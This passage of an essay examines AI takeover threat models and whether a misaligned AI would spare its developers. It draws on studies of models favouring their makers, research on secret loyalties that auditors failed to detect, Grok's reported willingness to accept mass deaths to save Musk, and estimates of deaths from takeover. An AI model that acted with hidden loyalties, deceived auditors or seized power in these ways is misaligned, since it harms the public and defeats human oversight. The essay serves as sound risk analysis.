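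The effect was modest. xAI's models scored 0.15 on a scale where 1 would mean complete favouritism. In one example, the researchers showed Claude Opus 4.7 a blog post by a customer who had waited over a month for Anthropic to fix a billing problem, and the model advised keeping the subscription. Protecting a company's reputation is very different from protecting its employees' lives. Finke and Casper leave open whether the companies trained this behaviour deliberately or by accident, or whether it emerged as a form of misalignment.

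Another experiment, reported in *Value Leakage* (2026), had less consistent results. Models estimated the chance that large language models would lead to artificial general intelligence by 2035. The question came with a social media post that tagged one of several AI companies. Claude Opus 4.7 gave a probability about 3.2% higher when the post tagged Anthropic. Two GPT models didn't favour OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a probability about 3.9% lower when the post tagged Google.

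Even an AI that strongly favoured its developers might be mistaken about who they are. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, asked models to match the names of AI models with good and bad words. When the researchers told GPT-4o that it was ChatGPT, it favoured GPT over Gemini in 94% of its answers. When they told it that it was Gemini, the figure fell to 0.2%. Across the experiments, models also favoured the companies and chief executives associated with the identity the researchers had given them.

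These results suggest that the models favoured whatever they believed was connected with themselves, rather than the people who had actually developed them. A superintelligence would be harder to mislead about its origins than GPT-4o was. But if it rewrote most of its code and came to think of itself as its own creation, its original developers might lose their special status.

xAI's chatbot, Grok, stated the most extreme preference for a maker. According to Futurism's *“MechaHitler” Strikes Back*, Grok wrote in a since-deleted post that it would accept the deaths of up to about half the world's population to save Elon Musk, the company's founder. A chatbot's reply to a provocative question is weak evidence of what a more capable system would do with power. Grok also favoured only the founder, rather than a staff of thousands. It justified its answer by claiming that Musk's work could benefit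 billions of people, a reason that would make little sense if nearly all of them were dead.

Being prominent in an AI's training could also be dangerous. Redwood Research considers it possible, though unlikely, that an AI would develop preferences about people that led it to kill them or alter them beyond recognition. An AI that wanted its developers' approval above all else might keep them alive but rewire their brains so that they always approved, which Redwood Research would count as death.

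### Helpers, bargains and small shelters

An AI might keep some people alive because it needed their help. Redwood Research suggests that killing fewer people could help it retain human allies for a transitional period. But AI developers would be among the first people a superintelligence no longer needed, since it would already be better at designing AI. It might still need people to repair turbines and run chip factories. If it spared people only because it needed them, electricians would survive for a time, but developers would survive only if they could do similar work.

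Before a takeover, developers have something to offer an AI, because they can give it access to computers or copy it. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* gives an example in its story about two AIs that become a world government. An AI that runs a social media service sends a robot with a bag of cash to an employee of an AI company. The employee, tempted by the money and a little afraid of the robot, hands over a copy of the company's most advanced system.

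After the takeover, the employee could not make the AI keep a promise. Bostrom allows that an AI might adopt promise-keeping as a final goal, but such an AI would keep its word to anyone who had made a deal with it, who could be a developer, a power company or a general. A promise to one engineer also wouldn't cover the colleagues whose security measures that engineer had helped the AI defeat.

In the Taxonomy's story, the staff of the company that made the AIs' robots side with the AIs because they know what the robots can do. But many people with no connection to the company also side with the AIs, and the AIs eventually kill them all.

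Saving a few people might also delay the AI's expansion less than saving everyone would. Greenblatt thinks delay is nearly all an AI would lose by sparing people. Suppose an AI would need a month to move everyone into shelters but only a day to move 5,000 people. It would lose about 16 trillionths of the resources it could ever reach if it waited a month, and about half a trillionth if it waited a day. An AI willing to give up five trillionths would save the 5,000 people and let everyone else die.

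This is a plausible way for a very small group to survive, but the calculation doesn't determine who would be in it. The AI might choose a town near a suitable mine, or pick people for their genetic variety. If it chose 5,000 people at random from the world's population, the chance of including anyone from a given company with 5,000 staff would be only about 0.3%.

### When the developers give the orders

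Developers could much more easily arrange to be the only survivors if the AI obeyed them. But if they ordered it to kill or dominate everyone else, that would be a human seizure of power, using an AI that worked as intended.

*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) distinguishes an AGI takeover catastrophe, in which a misaligned AI disempowers humanity, from an AGI misuse catastrophe, in which people use an aligned AI to do so. The paper uses "aligned" in the narrow sense of trying to do what the AI's designers or users want, however terrible. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that misuse on this scale requires an AI that is at least fairly well aligned, because nobody can carry out a long plan with a system that won't reliably follow it. They doubt that any human could be trusted with so much power.

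The Taxonomy offers a way to assign responsibility for "omnicide", the death of all or almost all humans, which would include a case with 5,000 survivors. It first separates intentional from unintentional cases, then divides the intentional ones by whether the intention belonged to a state, an institution, individuals or an AI, in that order. A case that fits more than one category goes into the earliest, so human intentions take precedence over an AI's.

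Knowing who survived would reveal little about who was responsible for the deaths. Suppose the only people left are the staff of one company. The deaths may have been unintentional, if an AI's factories ruined the planet as a side effect while the staff sat in a shelter. The company's management may have ordered the killings, which would make an institution responsible. One founder and a few friends may have killed everyone else intentionally, with the help of AI assistants. Or the AI may have decided to kill people without any human wanting it to.

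One of the Taxonomy's stories comes close to an outcome in which only the developers survive. Robotics companies fight their own governments, and one company secretly develops a pathogen and a vaccine. It releases the pathogen in desperation and keeps the vaccine to protect its staff and bargain for their safety. The bargaining fails, and most people die over the following months. Humans choose to use the pathogen, though robots help make it and drones release it.

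Sorting cases by intention leaves out recklessness. Developers who ignored clear warnings that their AI might kill people by accident would fall into the same category as developers who had no warning.

### Why a small group might choose it

YonatanK (2025), in *$500 bounty for engagement on asymmetric AI risk*, offered money to LessWrong readers who would take seriously the danger that a small group with obedient AI might deliberately kill almost everyone else. The argument behind this concern is that such a choice could be rational, because eight billion people compete for the planet's limited resources, and if a group killed 99.9% of them, the remaining eight million would have far more each.

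The argument is that killing people to reduce the population differs from killing them over religion or ideology. Survivors of an ideological purge would still disagree, so the killing might never end, whereas a smaller population would only have to keep to an agreed size. A smaller population might also find its own AI easier to supervise. If developers colluded and took everyone by surprise, they might not need an AI anywhere near human level to carry out the killing.

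The argument about resources is weakest when the AI is most capable. The sunlight reaching Earth amounts to about 22 megawatts per person. If AI-run industry captured 1% of it, everyone could use roughly 90 times as much energy as the average person does now. A group that killed the rest of humanity would gain more space, but little that it needed.

Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, similarly notes that someone who already rules the world and has plenty of everything has less practical reason to mistreat people. But he expects the kind of person who would seize power to be more callous than average, and possibly to have sadistic or vengeful motives that abundance wouldn't remove.

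Fear of rivals is a stronger motive for mass killing than scarcity, since other people could build their own AI. In a reply to YonatanK, Mitchell Porter says he thinks national leaders with a large enough lead in AI would disarm their rivals instead of exterminating them. They might permanently take away other countries' advanced technology and leave the people there to live as peasants. Porter also doubts that leaders would often have this choice, because a competitor is usually close behind.

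The early nuclear age provides a partial test of this kind of reasoning. It shows that an argument for mass killing can seem rational to a very clever person and still fail to persuade the people in power. The mathematician John von Neumann thought a nuclear war with the Soviet Union was inevitable and urged the United States to attack first. The government didn't, and the war he predicted hasn't happened.

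But some groups have wanted to be the only survivors. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, describes the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s. It predicted that most of humanity would die and its own members would be saved. Its leaders then tried to bring this about, and police found enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million people. The cult's attacks killed dozens. Nielsen worries that AI could give such groups the competence they have lacked. Aum is good evidence that the motive exists, but not that the people who run AI companies are likely to share it.

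Commenters on the forum also disagreed about how bad this outcome would be. Seth Herd didn't consider it an existential risk, because the killers would probably rebuild civilisation and preserve many human values. YonatanK replied to a similar comment that most people care a great deal about whether they, their friends and their relatives are killed.

### Coups and secret loyalties

A group that wants to seize power usually needs many helpers, any of whom might expose it. Suppose a plot requires 200 people, and each independently has a 2% chance of giving it away. The chance that at least one does is about 98%. If AI replaced all but five of the plotters, that chance would fall to about 10%, provided the AI itself kept the secret.

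The 2026 conference paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* examines how someone might obtain such an AI. A model has a secret loyalty if someone has deliberately made it advance a particular actor's interests without telling its operators, auditors or users. That actor, which the paper calls the principal, could be a hostile government or an executive at the company that built the model.

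*A research agenda for secret loyalties* distinguishes narrow loyalties from broad ones. A narrow loyalty might make a model insert a particular security flaw when it sees a password. A model with a broad loyalty would look for ways to help its principal in every conversation, using its own judgement about how to do so. Researchers have trained small open models to have narrow loyalties. Auditors who could study only the models' answers failed to distinguish them from ordinary models. Asking the models directly never revealed the loyalty, even when the auditors knew roughly what kind to look for. It is not yet known whether current methods can produce a broad loyalty.

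The paper gives reason to hope that secret loyalties can be detected, because a secret loyalty has a particular beneficiary. Testers can change the name of the person or company in a scenario and see whether the model behaves differently. Finke and Casper made a similar comparison and found favouritism that a single conversation could not have established.

Secret loyalty falls between ordinary misuse and misalignment. An AI that secretly served its company's chief executive would be working as the executive intended but betraying everyone else at the company. It would spare the people the executive told it to spare, who might not include the engineers who built it.

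In July 2025, users could see Grok 4 consulting Musk's stated views before it answered some politically sensitive questions. xAI said it hadn't intended this and attributed it to the model's knowledge of who had made it. If so, this wasn't a secret loyalty in the paper's sense, because nobody had deliberately built it in. A superintelligence that similarly favoured its makers without anyone intending it would be the closest thing to a misaligned AI that spared only them. One test for distinguishing this from a secret loyalty is whether the AI would stop killing people if the person it favoured told it to. That person would be in charge if it obeyed, but nobody would be in charge if it kept them safe and went on killing others.

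A coup could also turn into a takeover by the AI. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone attempting one would make it very easy for misaligned systems to seize power, because the plotters would have to trust the AI and couldn't easily use other people to control it. Porter likewise expects people who conquer the world with AI to end up dominated by it. A group that had killed everyone else would be especially vulnerable, because it would depend on machines for food and electricity and would have nobody to turn to if the machines stopped obeying.

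People who study these risks disagree about whether a takeover by AI or by humans would be worse. Davidson leans towards thinking AI rule would be less bad, partly because developers reward AIs for behaving well much more consistently than evolution rewarded humans. A LessWrong commenter on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* recalls that others had already considered the question and concluded that human rule would probably be better. However, Davidson's comparison covers the whole future, and a ruler that is better for the distant future could still be worse for people alive today.

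### What developers and the public have at stake

If a misaligned AI would kill its developers along with everyone else, they have the same selfish reason as the public to avoid building one. If they would command the AI, their interests could be very different. Let m be the chance that the AI is misaligned and kills everyone. Let x be the chance that, if it is aligned, the people who command it use it to kill or subjugate the rest. The commanders then face a risk of m, while everyone else faces a risk of

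m + (1 − m)x.

| | m | x | Risk to commanders | Risk to everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 20% | 10% | 20% | 28% |
| Alignment improves | 5% | 10% | 5% | 14.5% |
| Alignment improves and misuse becomes easier | 5% | 30% | 5% | 33.5% |

In this model, better alignment always helps the commanders, and it helps everyone else too unless it makes misuse much easier. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. They think developers could in principle align an AI without increasing that risk. For example, an AI firmly committed to protecting people from harm would refuse an order to kill them.

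Nielsen is more pessimistic, because people can remove such safeguards. He cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that it took only a few hundred dollars to retrain an open model to give far more help with making pandemic agents. An AI's developers would be best placed to remove the safeguards, since they have its weights and know how they trained it. A refusal is therefore better protection against outsiders than against the company's leadership.

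If developers share the public's risk, convincing them of the danger could make them much more careful, although competition might still push them to take chances. If they could end up in command, other people would need ways to keep them in check. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* recommends that companies tightly control access to the training process, even for executives. It also recommends that governments buy AI from several suppliers and get the tools to test it from someone else.

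"Developers" is too broad a term for the people who might gain from a seizure of power. A chief executive who took over the world with AI would have reason to fear the engineers who knew how to retrain it. Most of the company's staff would therefore be in a position closer to the public's than to the chief executive's.

Developers' beliefs also matter, even if they are wrong. A developer who expected a misaligned AI to spare its makers would see little personal danger in a 20% chance of misalignment, and might go ahead with a project that was likely to kill them too if it failed.

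## How many people would die, and how the estimates are built

Several people have estimated how many humans would die if misaligned AIs took over. Their estimates are conditional, meaning they assume a takeover has happened and leave out how likely one is. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% within a decade isn't conditional, and neither is the 10–20% chance of extinction that Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) attributes to the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

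These figures are judgments, because nobody has observed a takeover. Greenblatt, who wrote the most detailed estimate for Redwood Research, calls his notes "pretty low-effort" and the topic very speculative. An earlier estimate in the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, apparently also his, shows how easily such judgments can change. It began with a 50% chance that the AI would kill more than 99% of people. When someone asked why the figure was so high, the commenter thought a bit more and lowered it to about a third. A later edit reduced it to 20%. Still, an estimate built from separate parts is useful, because readers can find the part they disagree with and change it.

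### Greenblatt's estimate, step by step

Greenblatt considers three causes of death: industrial expansion, an active desire to kill people, and the takeover itself.

He thinks industrial expansion would kill everyone unless the AI had some motive to keep people alive. He puts the chance of at least a slight motive at about 85%. The AI might care about people a little, or it might expect someone else to reward it for sparing them. He then allows a 20% chance that a slight motive wouldn't be enough, for example because the AI was impatient or was racing against rivals. The chance that a slight motive exists and is enough is therefore

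0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68,

which he rounds to 70%.

Greenblatt also gives a 30% chance that the AI has a much stronger motive to spare people and would use more than a thousandth of its resources to do so. Such an AI would probably spare them even if it was impatient or had rivals. If it always spared them, the 20% would fall to 14%, and he uses 15%. Some AIs might not want to expand quickly, which improves people's chances a little more. He concludes that industrial expansion has about a 25% chance of killing a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance of killing everyone. He gives no separate argument for the step from 25% to 15%.

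The other two causes add less to the risk of extinction. He puts the chance that an AI would actively want to kill people, or do something to them as bad as death, and that everyone would die as a result, at 4%. If industrial expansion doesn't kill everyone, he thinks the takeover itself has a 5% chance of doing so. The three figures add up to

15% + 4% + 5% = 24%,

or roughly 25%.

In the other 75% of cases, Greenblatt expects about 35% of people to die on average. The expected share of humanity that dies is therefore

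0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 35% ≈ 51%.

That is about four billion people, but it is an average of very different outcomes, not a prediction that half of humanity would die. The 35% is also an average, and would be correct if 5% of people died in half of those cases and 65% in the other half.

### Changing one number

One commenter on Redwood Research's notes shared many of Greenblatt's intuitions but couldn't go above 10–15% for the chance that an AI would care even slightly. They attributed about 1 percentage point to concern left over from training, 1 to trade with humans who survived in other branches of the world, and 5–10 to trade with aliens.

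The commenter thinks lasting concern for people is so hard to produce in an AI that developers who managed it would probably have prevented the takeover too. A takeover would then be evidence that the AI didn't care. Suppose half of all powerful AIs care about people. If those AIs have a 10% chance of taking over and the others have a 50% chance, only one takeover in six would involve an AI that cares. The argument is good for strong concern but weaker for slight concern, because an AI willing to give up only a billionth of its resources for people has almost as much reason to take over as one that would give up nothing.

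To see how much the disagreement matters, let p be the chance of a slight motive. Greenblatt's final figures imply that such a motive is enough 85% of the time, so the chance that it is missing or insufficient is 1 − 0.85p. With his value for p, this is 28%. He puts the chance that industrial expansion kills everyone at 15%, a little over half of that. The table's third column keeps this ratio. In the last column, everyone is assumed to die whenever the motive is missing or insufficient. Both columns include Greenblatt's 4% and 5% for the other two causes and treat all three causes as independent.

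| Chance of a slight motive | Motive missing or insufficient | Chance of extinction, Greenblatt's ratio | Chance of extinction, no survivors when the motive fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 28% | 22% | 34% |
| 50% | 58% | 37% | 61% |
| 12.5% | 89% | 53% | 90% |

The top row is 22% instead of 24% because cases where two causes would each have killed everyone are counted only once. Moving from Greenblatt's 85% to the middle of the commenter's range more than doubles the chance of extinction. The last column is probably the better guide to the commenter's view, since Greenblatt agrees that an AI with no motive to spare people would kill everyone.

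The middle row also fits someone who accepts Greenblatt's 85% but thinks a slight motive would be enough only half the time. So a reader could be fairly optimistic about whether AIs will care and still think extinction is more likely than he does.

### Where the estimates differ

In his comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano says a takeover has "more like a 50% than a 99% chance" of involving billions of deaths. Greenblatt's 50% is instead the average share of people who die. If a takeover had a 50% chance of killing two billion of the world's eight billion people and otherwise killed nobody, Christiano's figure would be right, but the average share would be only 12.5%.

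Christiano could believe that the chance of an AI caring a little about people is as low as 50%, but not as low as 10%. He still expects many deaths. He thinks an AI might kill people for their resources out of complete indifference, but he considers this less likely than a conflict between AIs, a weak AI killing people to win, or an AI having some other preference that conflicts with human survival.

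Greenblatt's 85% chance that an AI would have at least a slight motive to spare people depends heavily on trade. In discussing his notes, he put the chance that an AI would be slightly kind at roughly 50%. To reach 85%, someone would have to offer the AI enough to spare people in 70% of the cases where it isn't kind. The commenter who disagreed with him gave 1% to kindness and at most 11% to trade. If the commenter accepted Greenblatt's estimate for either kindness or trade, the commenter's chance of a slight motive would rise above 50%.

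Yudkowsky and Soares are close to certain that everyone would die. They expect any concern an AI has for people to become distorted, and they give little weight to trade as a reason for it to keep people alive. But Soares is less certain about the details than the title of his book suggests. He told Christiano that he wasn't arguing with high confidence against a small human future in an alien zoo or on an asteroid turned into a computer. He hadn't thought much about which was more likely, because he cares more about who controls the rest of the universe. He still thinks every plausible future for humanity involves something he would call death.

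Different definitions of death account for only part of the gap. Greenblatt already counts forced uploads as deaths, and he says this makes little difference to his figures. The rest comes from disagreement about how often an AI would keep people alive in a form they would accept.

### Deaths during the seizure of power

Greenblatt expects the takeover itself to kill about a quarter of humanity on average, not counting any extinction caused by industrial expansion. He thinks the share could be most people or almost nobody, depending partly on how powerful the AI is.

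A weaker AI may kill more people than a stronger one because it has more to gain by killing them. Suppose that killing most of humanity would raise a weak AI's chance of a successful takeover from 60% to 75%, and a much stronger AI's chance from 99.9% to 99.95%. Suppose both AIs value those people's lives at 1% of everything they hope to gain. The weak AI would kill them because 15 percentage points is far more than 1%, but the strong AI would let them live because it would gain only 0.05 percentage points.

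After an incomplete takeover, an AI that controls most of the world might also kill people if they could still threaten its power.

One reason Greenblatt's expected death toll isn't higher is that human coups usually kill only a small fraction of a country's people, and plotters often do best by avoiding bloodshed. One critic objected that plotters also want a population to rule, which an AI wouldn't need. Greenblatt answered that rulers who live off mineral wealth need few citizens too, yet their coups aren't usually massacres. Coups are reasonable evidence that a small force can take over a government without killing many people, but they are weaker evidence about an AI that also has to stop people from building a rival.

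Greenblatt also asks whether killing 90% of people would help an AI much more than killing 30%. Once armies and governments could no longer resist, further killing might gain it very little. This is a reason to think a takeover could kill billions without coming close to extinction.

Failed takeover attempts add to the deaths because an AI that succeeds may not be the first to try. Suppose each attempt has a 20% chance of success, so that on average four fail before one succeeds. If each failure kills 3% of the people still alive, about 11% of humanity will have died before the successful attempt begins. However, one deadly failure might persuade governments to stop AI development, which would prevent further attempts.

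Several rogue AIs would be more likely than one to cause mass deaths, because each would be in a different situation and mass killing might help only some of them. If each of ten rogue AIs has a 10% chance of being in a situation where mass killing helps it, the chance that at least one is in such a situation is about 65%. Greenblatt therefore thinks that preventing some takeover attempts could save many lives, even if a takeover eventually happens.

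### The difficulty of killing everyone

Some forecasters doubt that even a hostile AI could kill the last few thousand people. Many of them took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants included 89 experts in various fields and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about short-term events.

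The median superforecaster gave AI a 2.13% chance of killing more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, according to a summary Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute. The group's median for AI causing extinction, which the tournament defined as a population below 5,000, was 0.38%. The AI experts' medians were 12% and 3%. Both groups thus thought extinction several times less likely than the death of more than a tenth of humanity. None of these figures is conditional on a takeover, and the forecasters made them before ChatGPT came out.

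Several teams argued that people are too widely scattered for an AI to kill them all. About two million live in the Sahara, and roughly 10,000 belong to uncontacted tribes. One team compared such people to raccoons, which an AI would have no reason to exterminate because they don't threaten it. Other forecasters answered that an AI might invent technologies nobody has thought of yet.

The comparison with raccoons works well if the AI kills only to remove rivals, but not if its industry makes the planet uninhabitable, because that could kill people in remote places without the AI looking for them.

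In a 2025 report, the RAND Corporation, a research institute known for its work on nuclear strategy, examined whether an AI could kill everyone, but not whether it would try. Michael Vermeer, who led the research, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. Killing 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species.

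RAND's researchers studied three known dangers and concluded that extinction would be very hard to bring about, though not impossible. They thought an AI would have to meet four conditions:

- it aims to cause extinction;
- it controls the physical systems it would need;
- it can persuade people to help and hide what it is doing;
- it can keep operating without people.

RAND's conclusion is more reassuring about an AI that tries to kill everyone while humans still govern than about one that has already taken over. After a takeover, the AI would already control the physical systems and would have much less need to hide. Vermeer also says that none of his team's scenarios could happen by accident, but the three dangers they studied didn't include industrial expansion, which could kill everyone even if the AI weren't trying to.

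*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, argues that an AI can gain control by killing very few people, and can then take as long as it likes to kill the rest. Its example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 people, roughly one in 8,000 of the country's nine million, and led the Netherlands to surrender. This count leaves out the soldiers killed in the days before, but the total would still be a tiny fraction of the population.

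This convincingly answers the claim that an AI would have to hunt everyone down before anyone could stop it. But it also supports Greenblatt's view that a takeover might kill few people. The AI would still need a reason to kill the survivors later, or at least to do something that would kill them.

The estimate can depend heavily on the length of time it covers. If an AI's activities gave the last human communities a 1% chance of dying out each century, the chance of extinction would be about 3% over 300 years and 63% over 10,000 years. Greenblatt's definition covers only the first 300 years, so someone could accept his estimate and still expect humans to die out eventually.

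In a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters and experts who responded estimated the chance of human extinction, assuming that artificial general intelligence had arrived by 2070. The superforecasters' median was 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2200. The experts' median rose only from 6% to 7%.

The difficulty of killing everyone also divided participants in a follow-up project in 2023, in which 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks examining their disagreement. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the worried group ended with a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptics with 0.12%. One of the main reasons for the gap was disagreement about whether killing all humans would remain difficult for an advanced AI.

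The two groups were much closer about the next thousand years. The sceptics put the chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being at 30%, and the worried group put it at 40%. They were closer partly because this list of outcomes is broader, but also because the sceptics expected change to come more slowly. Their median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the worried group.

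### Whether "everyone dies" misleads

If Christiano or Greenblatt is right, many people might survive a takeover, and the claim that everyone would die is too strong. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* argued that the claim could also be deceptive. Most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies, whereas Soares cares more about the galaxies. If he told people, without checking carefully, that they would almost certainly die, he might be frightening them into supporting what he wanted for other reasons. The commenter compared this to a climate activist falsely saying that missing the next emissions target would soon kill everyone.

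Soares rejected the charge. He agreed that he shouldn't say humanity will die if he means it will be confined to the solar system with primitive technology, but he considers that outcome unlikely. He also doesn't think he has to mention every strange way someone might live on. He pointed out that many people who believe in an afterlife still warn their friends about deadly dangers without adding that death may not be the end. He suspects that people who say they care mainly about themselves and their families would change their minds if they thought about it more.

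Soares isn't lying, since he believes what he says. But his comparison with the afterlife works only for futures in which people's bodies die first, and in Greenblatt's shelters people would stay alive in the ordinary sense. Someone who hears that everyone will die can't tell from that claim that other specialists who fear a takeover put the chance of extinction at about a quarter. The commenter is right that the difference matters to listeners, whatever Soares cares about most.

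At least one reader of the debate had thought that nearly everyone in the field expected a misaligned AI to kill all humans. After reading the comments, this reader no longer knew whether "P(doom)", a common term for the chance of disaster from AI, meant the chance of misaligned AI, of everyone dying, or of bad outcomes in general.

Greenblatt thinks the exact chance of extinction after a takeover should rarely affect what people do. In his view, someone who lowered their estimate from 90% to 10% would still have about as much reason to prevent a takeover. That seems right for governments deciding whether to regulate AI. It may be less true for a seriously ill person weighing the hope that AI will find a cure against the chance of being killed.

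### Expecting a takeover without expecting extinction

Christiano has doubts about extinction but still takes the risk of takeover seriously. In his September 2026 *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, he wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and "most people could die". He put the overall risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years, and described these numbers as subjective beliefs rather than the output of a model.

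Two months later, Christiano told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Christiano, 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). He meant that AIs would decide what happens on Earth, and that even the American president could no more stop them than an ordinary person could stop the US military. He thought the chance would be something like a coin flip if companies built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He hoped the real chance was much lower, but still considered it exceptionally high with realistic government action.

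Christiano said it was reasonably likely that many people would die during a takeover, or soon afterwards if they couldn't keep their environment habitable. He added that a takeover would end human self-determination even if people survived it.
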